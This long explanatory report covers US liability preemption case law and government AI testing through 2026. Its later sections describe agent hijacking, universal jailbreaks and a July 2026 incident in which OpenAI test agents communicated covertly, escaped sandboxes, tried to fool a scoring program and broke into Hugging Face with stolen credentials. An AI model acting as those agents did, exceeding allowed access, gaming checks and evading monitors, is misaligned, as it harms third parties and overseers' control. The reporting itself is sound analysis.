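The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Merck had done so.

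A manufacturer will seldom pass this test if it never asks to add a warning or if it gives the FDA an incomplete account of the danger. Companies therefore have a reason to tell the FDA everything and ask for a clear answer.

### Roundup and the 2026 decision

The most recent major case is about pesticides, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* on June 25, 2026.

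The pesticide statute has a preemption clause much like the one for devices, and the majority thought *Riegel* decided the case. Before registering a pesticide, the EPA must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or requires a change. A verdict that Roundup needed a cancer warning would add to what the EPA required.

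The EPA had also examined the risk that Durnell sued over. In 1991, it concluded that glyphosate, then Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. It reviewed glyphosate again after a World Health Organization agency classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015, and reached the same conclusion. A federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, which weakens this record, but it is still much stronger than the record in Levine's case.

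The majority distinguished an earlier case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers said that a pesticide had stunted their crops. The EPA had not checked whether that pesticide worked, so its approval of the label did not block claims about performance.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. The statute describes registration as "prima facie evidence" that a label complies with the law, which means that other evidence can outweigh it. Jackson argued that a label could therefore have the EPA's approval and still lack a necessary warning. She noted that the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 and then penalised Monsanto because the label did not warn that the product could leak onto the user. The government's lawyer had told the Court that the EPA does not bring such cases, but Jackson's example shows that it had done so at least once and did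 not regard its own approval as final.

Joshua Hjelmaas of Iowa State University concludes that the decision ends the main argument in thousands of Roundup cases (*SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products with similar preemption clauses, including over-the-counter drugs. That prediction may be too broad, because the statute on over-the-counter drugs also preserves state product liability claims. The decision does not change the law for brand-name prescription drugs, for which Congress has still not written a preemption clause.

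### Michigan's experiment

States can protect manufacturers too, and Michigan went further than any other state. A 1995 law protected a drug company from liability if the FDA had approved its drug and both the drug and its label complied with that approval. If Levine had received her injection in Michigan, she would have had no claim against Wyeth, because Phenergan carried the approved label.

A company lost its immunity under the law if it had bribed an official, or if it had withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. Patients struggled to use the exception for misleading the FDA. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in a different case that federal law bars claims for defrauding the FDA, because policing fraud is the agency's own job. A federal appeals court then decided that patients in Michigan could rely on the exception only if the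 federal government had already found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008 without resolving the question.

A patient with good evidence that a company had misled the FDA might still have lost because the FDA had not noticed or had not acted. A safe harbour for AI developers would have the same problem. The public would learn about concealed test results mainly through lawsuits, and the safe harbour would stop most of those lawsuits at the start.

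Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal in December 2023, and it took effect in February 2024. Drug companies in Michigan now face much the same rules as elsewhere.

### What a careful review can miss

The main legal reason most claims over brand-name drugs survived is that Congress never removed them. Keeping them also makes practical sense because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects.

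Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and the company tests it on 3,000. The chance that none of them gets liver failure is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%, so the company and the FDA could do everything right and still miss the risk. If 2 million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will get liver failure. Trials can also miss harms that take years to develop, or that mostly affect people the company excluded, such as pregnant women.

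In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often new safety problems emerge. They identified all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and followed them until early 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), and FDA safety communications about newly recognised risks.

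They found 123 such events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The events affected 71 of the 222 products, or 32%, and the first event for an affected product typically came about four years after approval.

The study shows that an approval reflects what was known at the time, and that for about a third of these drugs the FDA later added important safety information. A rule that treated approval as conclusive proof of safety would have been wrong about many of them. This doesn't mean the FDA was wrong to approve them, since nearly all stayed on the market and a drug can be well worth taking even with a new boxed warning. The study also misses any danger that the FDA had not acted on.

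Problems were about twice as common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Reviewers may have been rushed, or they may have taken longest over the drugs they were least sure about. Drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer problems than average, so speed alone can't explain the pattern.

### Five conditions for protection

No court has set out a complete list of conditions for letting an agency's decision replace a jury's, but the cases, Michigan's experience and Downing's results suggest five. The more of them a review system meets, the stronger the argument for protecting companies that pass.

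1. Review is compulsory. If a company can choose whether to take part, it can hold back its riskiest product or pull out when the results look bad.
2. The agency applies a standard fixed in advance, and the standard is about safety. Lohr's pacemaker lead met a standard, but it was the wrong one.
3. The agency has made a finding on the very risk that the claimant is suing over. The EPA had done this for glyphosate and cancer, while the FDA had hardly thought about the IV-push method.
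4. The agency had full information. A company that conceals a danger should not benefit from the agency's failure to find it. It also matters who is allowed to prove the concealment, as patients in Michigan discovered.
5. The company has duties after release, and the agency has powers to match. Otherwise protection would continue after new evidence had undermined the original decision, with nobody obliged to do anything about it.

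These conditions are better as a guide to when protection makes sense than as a predictor of what courts have done. The generic drug cases fit worst, because Mensing and Bartlett lost even though the FDA had never considered and rejected what they were asking for. *Riegel* fits only partly, because the Court didn't ask whether the FDA had studied the particular way the catheter failed. The agency's approval of the device as a whole was enough.

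The fifth condition can also count against a company. Wyeth's continuing duty to update its label was one of the main reasons Levine could sue. In Durnell's case the majority drew the opposite conclusion from continuing duties and powers, reasoning that the EPA could deal with new evidence without juries. The cases differ because Wyeth, unlike Monsanto on the majority's reading, could strengthen its warning without waiting for permission.

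Whether federal law had fixed the product's design or label turns out to be the best predictor of the results.

| Case | Did the agency rule on the specific risk? | Had federal law fixed the design or label? | Did the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr*, cleared device | No | No | Yes |
| *Riegel*, approved device | Only on the device as a whole | Yes | No |
| *Levine*, brand-name drug | No | No, Wyeth could add warnings | Yes |
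| *Mensing*, generic drug | No | Yes | No |
| *Bartlett*, generic drug | Only on the drug as a whole | Yes | No |
| *Albrecht*, brand-name drug | Disputed | Depends on what the FDA refused | Sent back to lower courts |
| *Durnell*, pesticide | Yes | Yes | No |

This pattern is partly fair, because it is hard to blame a company for failing to do what the law forbade. But it leaves the injured person without compensation, and it can protect a product whose dangers no official has examined. A legislature writing rules for AI could instead make protection depend directly on the five conditions, including a finding on the risk that caused the harm.

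## How do the UK and US governments test a model, and can it fail?

An AI model can't fail a British or American government test the way a drug can fail at the FDA, which can refuse to approve it. Neither government has published a pass mark or requires developers to submit their models, and the agencies that run the tests cannot stop a release. The US government did force two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, which are not part of its testing programme.

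### How the agencies tested ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites, fill in forms and run programs for a user, much like the debt collector's agent in the hospital case. Both UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and OpenAI described the work in a blog post that September. The post is the company's own account, but it describes the procedure unusually clearly.

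The testing depended on voluntary agreements. The US centre signed one with OpenAI in August 2024 that gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI also relied on OpenAI's cooperation.

CAISI looked at the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, particularly whether an attacker could make the agent act against its user. Its staff used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the version OpenAI released. UK AISI looked at biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, it tested the safeguards OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

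OpenAI gave the British testers much more access than a customer would get, including prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that would not refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of an internal monitor that looks for dangerous conversations. It also switched off some protections for them. A product may have several layers of protection, and if testers attack them all at once and fail, they can't tell whether every layer works or only one does. They can find out by switching the layers off one at a time.

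CAISI found two fairly ordinary software flaws. At first its staff thought the agent's other protections would prevent an attacker from using them. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

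UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some described universal jailbreaks, methods that get round a model's safeguards for almost any harmful question. OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of the filters that screen conversations.

These tests made ChatGPT Agent safer, but nobody decided whether it had passed. CAISI found an attack that worked half the time, which sounds like a failing result. But OpenAI had already released the product, and CAISI could not have ordered a fix or a recall.

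### What counts as a bad result?

The agencies publish measurements and leave the reader to judge them. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI reported on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the best earlier model.

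UK AISI set no rule for passing, so it is hard to say whether Mythos Preview passed or failed. It failed if a model must never complete the attack, but passed if it only has to fall short in most attempts. Anthropic had already made its own decision to give the model only to selected organisations.

CAISI came closer to a verdict in September 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions. CAISI presented these findings as serious shortcomings, but the model remained available to download. CAISI can't stop American developers from releasing a model, and it has even less influence over Chinese developers.

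Both agencies have avoided certifying models. When the British government set up its institute in November 2023, it said testing was not meant to designate any system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for a developer's decision to release. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They called the findings "preliminary" and said more time and resources might have changed the conclusions.

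These disclaimers resemble the FDA's letter warning Medtronic not to describe the clearance of Lora Lohr's pacemaker lead as approval. They would make it awkward for a developer to tell a jury that the government had found its model safe. The developer could still tell the jury what the testers measured, and good results might help its case a lot.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Staff from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

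Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if someone stole it or bypassed its safeguards. But the public never gets that version, so an alarming result doesn't necessarily show that the product is dangerous. A developer could also finish its safeguards after CAISI had finished testing, and then nobody in government would have tested the safeguards that customers rely on.

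NIST reported that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations" by May. At least some involved models that were still unreleased, but the total number done before release is unclear because the preceding text describes testing both before and after release. NIST also did not say how many models were tested or how often a test had led a developer to delay or change a release.

The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. Its page showed an error message on the afternoon of May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal.

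### The order of June 2

Some administration officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI". In late May, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an order on testing, but Trump cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump signed a very similar order on June 2. The main change Lennett identified was that the period of government access fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

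*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. Officials were to build classified tests of models' hacking ability and choose a threshold. The NSA director then decides whether a model exceeds it, which would make the model a "covered frontier model".

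Suppose Merrow, the invented developer from the discussion of the Illinois bill, is training a new model. Under the order the process would go like this:

1. Merrow asks the government whether its model is covered.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides, using the classified tests.
3. If the model is covered, Merrow can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other organisations get it.
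4. Merrow and the government choose "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities, which use the model early to strengthen their defences.
5. Merrow releases the model to the public when it likes.

Merrow can decline to take part at any stage. The government can get at most 30 days of access, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. The 30 days are counted back from the date when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Merrow planned to give it to banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's access would begin on August 2 at the earliest.

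The threshold is the closest thing in the American system to a pass mark, but it sorts models by how good they are at hacking. A model that is very good at it becomes "covered", and its developer may then share it with the government. Less capable models get no special attention. The order doesn't set a second, higher threshold above which a developer should hold the model back.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the testing provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating a licence or remove powers that the executive branch already has under other laws.

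The order also creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person". In the hospital case, therefore, the order itself wouldn't entitle the developer to protection or the family to a tested model. Both sides could still try to use the test as evidence.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "fiction", Lennett reported. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray noted that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are classified, and that the public had no chance to comment on them, though it usually does for a federal standard.

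### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for developers, and they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the tests were ready but did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Officials met companies the next day and told them the framework would stay private.

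Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They also said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, even though a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

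During the review, only some government employees can use the model, and they must keep it in a high-security environment and log who has access. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the outcome. The same sources said officials had encouraged companies to hand over models close to their final form. This would partly solve the problem of testing a version that nobody will use, but it leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

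Secrecy made it harder for companies to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Even companies that attended were working partly from memory, since officials had not let them scan or photograph the document. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reported that people in the industry still didn't know how to begin the process, who would examine their models, or which models counted. One of them told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". Axios also reported that the framework had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public.

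The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The September accord and the position now

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these steps involves a government test. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of writing the steps into law later.

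Critics thought the accord was too vague. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the harms of AI would take "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. The accord also added little for some of the companies, which were already following part of its terms or had promised to.

The White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" on the same day. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). This is probably why CAISI became CAISSI.

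On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later told developers to disclose incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The testing centre has become less visible. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to the White House, which raises questions about its independence.

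Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of questions for measuring how much a model could help with dangerous chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the CAISSI partnership. A published benchmark lets outsiders repeat a measurement, but someone still has to decide how high a score is too high.

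In early December 2026, an American developer can give its model to CAISSI under a voluntary agreement, use the NSA's classified process, do both, or do neither. A British developer can choose whether to give its model to UK AISI. This testing lacks two of the conditions that strengthen the case for liability protection in drug and device law. Review isn't compulsory, and nobody outside the process can check what standard the agency applied.

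### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government can still stop a model. In June, after Anthropic widened access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos, the White House imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026).

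Export controls can have this effect because US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. A company that sells a model to the general public can't easily check every user's citizenship. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't enforce the rule, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The trigger was apparently a jailbreak reported by another private company. Anthropic says it had tested the model with government officials beforehand, and that they had assured it the model was safe. Londoño writes that the government relied on verbal evidence for the controls and produced no report of an expert evaluation. After private negotiations, the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return. It came back with stricter safeguards, which passed more requests to weaker models.

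OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after the White House reportedly asked it to. A request has no legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its main product for weeks.

Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, yet thinks the current arrangement may be worse. An agency like the FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks, work within limits Congress has set, and give reasons a company can challenge. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and warns that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation.

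The complaint about unknown standards is hard to answer, but the warning about retaliation doesn't fit the facts very well. Anthropic says it had taken part in testing, and the government stopped its models anyway. So cooperating may not protect a developer from the government, which is a different problem from being punished for refusing.

The government also probably doesn't run anything as consistent as a licensing system. Axios reported that by early September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's own highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Axios mentioned no attempt to block it. Later that month OpenAI itself failed a different model, halting its rollout over safety concerns. So far developers have had far more opportunity to fail models than any agency has.

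If the hospital case had happened in August and the debt collector's agent had been running on Fable 5, Anthropic's lawyers could have told the court that the government had investigated the model's safeguards, taken it off the market, and let it back only after the company had strengthened them. That intervention looks more like a finding on a specific risk than anything the ordinary testing programme produces.

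Lifting an export control would still be weak grounds for immunity. It means that the government no longer objects to foreigners having the technology, and officials could decide that for commercial or diplomatic reasons. Without published reasoning, a judge couldn't tell whether officials had examined the risk of an AI agent hacking a hospital or had concluded only that one jailbreak no longer worked. The EPA's published reasoning on glyphosate gave the judges in the Roundup case a far better record.

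### The security case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on real software, and a test on chemical weapons may contain dangerous questions. If the questions became public, they could also end up in later models' training data, and a model might then get a high score because it was trained on the answers.

The threshold is sensitive because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it. For example, if the NSA designated any model that solved more than 60% of the agency's test tasks, a developer could train its model to fail enough of them to score 58%, and avoid the designation without making the model much safer. Detailed results could also help an enemy decide which model to steal and what to use it for.

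These arguments apply to the questions, the threshold and some of the results, but they don't explain why the framework should be private. According to The Next Web, officials have classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which they have chosen not to release. The government could publish the rules on who may submit a model, which version it wants, how long it keeps the model and who makes the decision, and an enemy would learn very little.

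Similarly, the FDA keeps a company's trade secrets, such as manufacturing details, out of the public record. But after approving a new drug, it normally publishes its reviewers' analysis of the evidence, so people can read why it approved the drug.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside checks the result. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and staff who can work with classified material, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add some delay, which matters when the review lasts 30 days at most, but it would give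 the government a second opinion without disclosing the test.

An outside check of this kind would be less useful to someone who is suing. In an American civil case, the government can refuse to hand over information if disclosing it would endanger national security. If the NSA had found that the model in the hospital case was good at breaking into networks, the family might never find out. The developer, for its part, might not be allowed to show the jury a reassuring result.

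## Do the tests cover the harms people sue over?

The tests mostly don't cover these harms. The British and American agencies concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, while the best-known injury lawsuits against AI developers concern what a chatbot told someone who was suicidal, deluded or ill. The tests and the lawsuits overlap most on damage done by AI agents. Even there, the agencies have mostly measured whether a model can hack, while the people suing want to know why a model hacked someone without being told to.

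### What the agencies test

CAISI evaluates AI abilities that could threaten national security. NIST says it focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also checks foreign models for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that the maker could exploit later. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself doesn't threaten national security in any ordinary sense, so CAISI has no obvious reason to test for it.

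UK AISI tests more areas. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Some of these are narrower than they sound. The autonomy tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measure whether a model can speed up AI research, copy itself onto other computers, or do simpler tasks that lead up to these. An agent could score poorly on all of these tests and still delete a customer's database.

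Most of what UK AISI has published on human influence, the area that sounds closest to the lawsuits, is research on a risk rather than a test that every new model goes through before release. UK AISI surveyed 2,028 people about how often they used AI for company or emotional support. It also studied a Reddit forum for users of a companion app, some of whom described withdrawal symptoms when the service went down. Its other work includes large experiments on persuasion and a finding that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A plaintiff might cite this research to show that developers knew about a risk, but no one can learn from it how a particular model will answer a suicidal user.

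The tests of individual models look quite different. In late 2024, the joint British and American tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also checked the safeguards on Anthropic's model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two agencies' evaluation of a Chinese model, was about hacking. UK AISI has also examined an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developer or users didn't intend.

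These tests can be very useful for the risks they cover. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed all the biological-weapons weaknesses that UK AISI had found in it, according to CEPA, a think tank.

### Suicide, delusions and medical advice

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing to release GPT-4o ahead of a competitor. Their claims include negligence and defective design.

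OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It told the court that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the month after the suit was filed that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

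A government test would have been little use to either side in the lawsuit. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, three months before the US centre had an agreement with the company. UK AISI published its first technical results in May too, covering hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. None of those tests covered how a model treats a suicidal teenager over several months of conversation.

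By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to kill themselves and helped others plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

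The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents and of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

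OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

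These suits rely on consumer protection law, and many of the claims are about deception. A statute that protected tested models from negligence claims might let the states pursue much of their case while blocking claims from a family like the Raines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in grew out of OpenAI's own safety testing. To find out how well its models could hack, the company gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to see the most they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents.

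Most of the damage came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, contributed less.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe several warnings the company had. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking for it in a software library that all the agents shared. Other agents began leaving notes there too, and by May 26 some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On June 27 an alert led security staff to agents that were using the library as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

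A week later the agents had taken the library down by overloading it. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company blocked the routes they had used and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the problem didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.

The agents had a new message board by July 8. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

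Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without hacking anything. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how an agent got its flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for a way to fool the scoring program. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight than METR does on the agents' search for solutions.

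On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its cloud and messaging systems, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. One wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, while others called it unethical and left.

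Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to check whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't discover that the intruder was its own agents until July 20, the day after agents had taken over one of OpenAI's research clusters and set off an alarm.

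OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but hadn't used it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the break-in, so the version it had in July may not have done as well. Still, a lawyer using Hand's formula would point out that switching on a monitor the company already had would probably have been a small burden.

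METR's findings also have limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and did not check OpenAI's own report.

### California's suit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that the company is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public, and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

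The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by handing over little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

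Even if CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and measured its hacking ability perfectly, the results would have little bearing on Bonta's allegations, which are about how OpenAI supervised its own experiments.

The table compares the harms alleged in all these suits with the closest work the agencies have published.

| Harm alleged | Did a government test address it? | What the closest test or study measured |
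|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | No | How often people use AI for emotional support |
| Delusions | Not directly | How a user's phrasing affects a model's tendency to agree |
| Dangerous medical advice | No | Whether a model helps with dangerous biology or chemistry |
| Help with planning shootings | No | Whether safeguards block help with biological weapons |
| Hacking by agents acting on their own | Partly | Hacking ability, escapes from sandboxes, and unprompted attacks in simulations |
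| Misleading the public about safety | No | None, because the claim is about a company's statements |

The tests partly cover hacking by agents, mainly because of UK AISI's work. In March 2026 it published a test of whether agents can escape from a sandbox, four months before OpenAI's agents did so. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Those attacks are close to what California is suing over, but the report came out weeks after Astra's release. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent dealt with outsiders hijacking an agent, and nobody had hijacked OpenAI's agents when they escaped in July.

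### Harm before any test

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place when a developer prepares to release a model. OpenAI never planned to release its prototype, so the prototype would never have had one. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, it described another incident, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

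An agency could test earlier, but it would have to keep testing a model through months of training, because the model's behaviour changes as it trains. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run, so an inspection in the first week might have found very little of it.

Testing can also cause harm. During a routine UK AISI hacking test in 2026, agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that Irregular, one of its outside testers, set up its test environment wrongly and let models reach the public internet. If an agent had wrecked somebody's business during a government test, it would be strange to deny the owner compensation because the developer had cooperated with the test.

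### Harm from later changes

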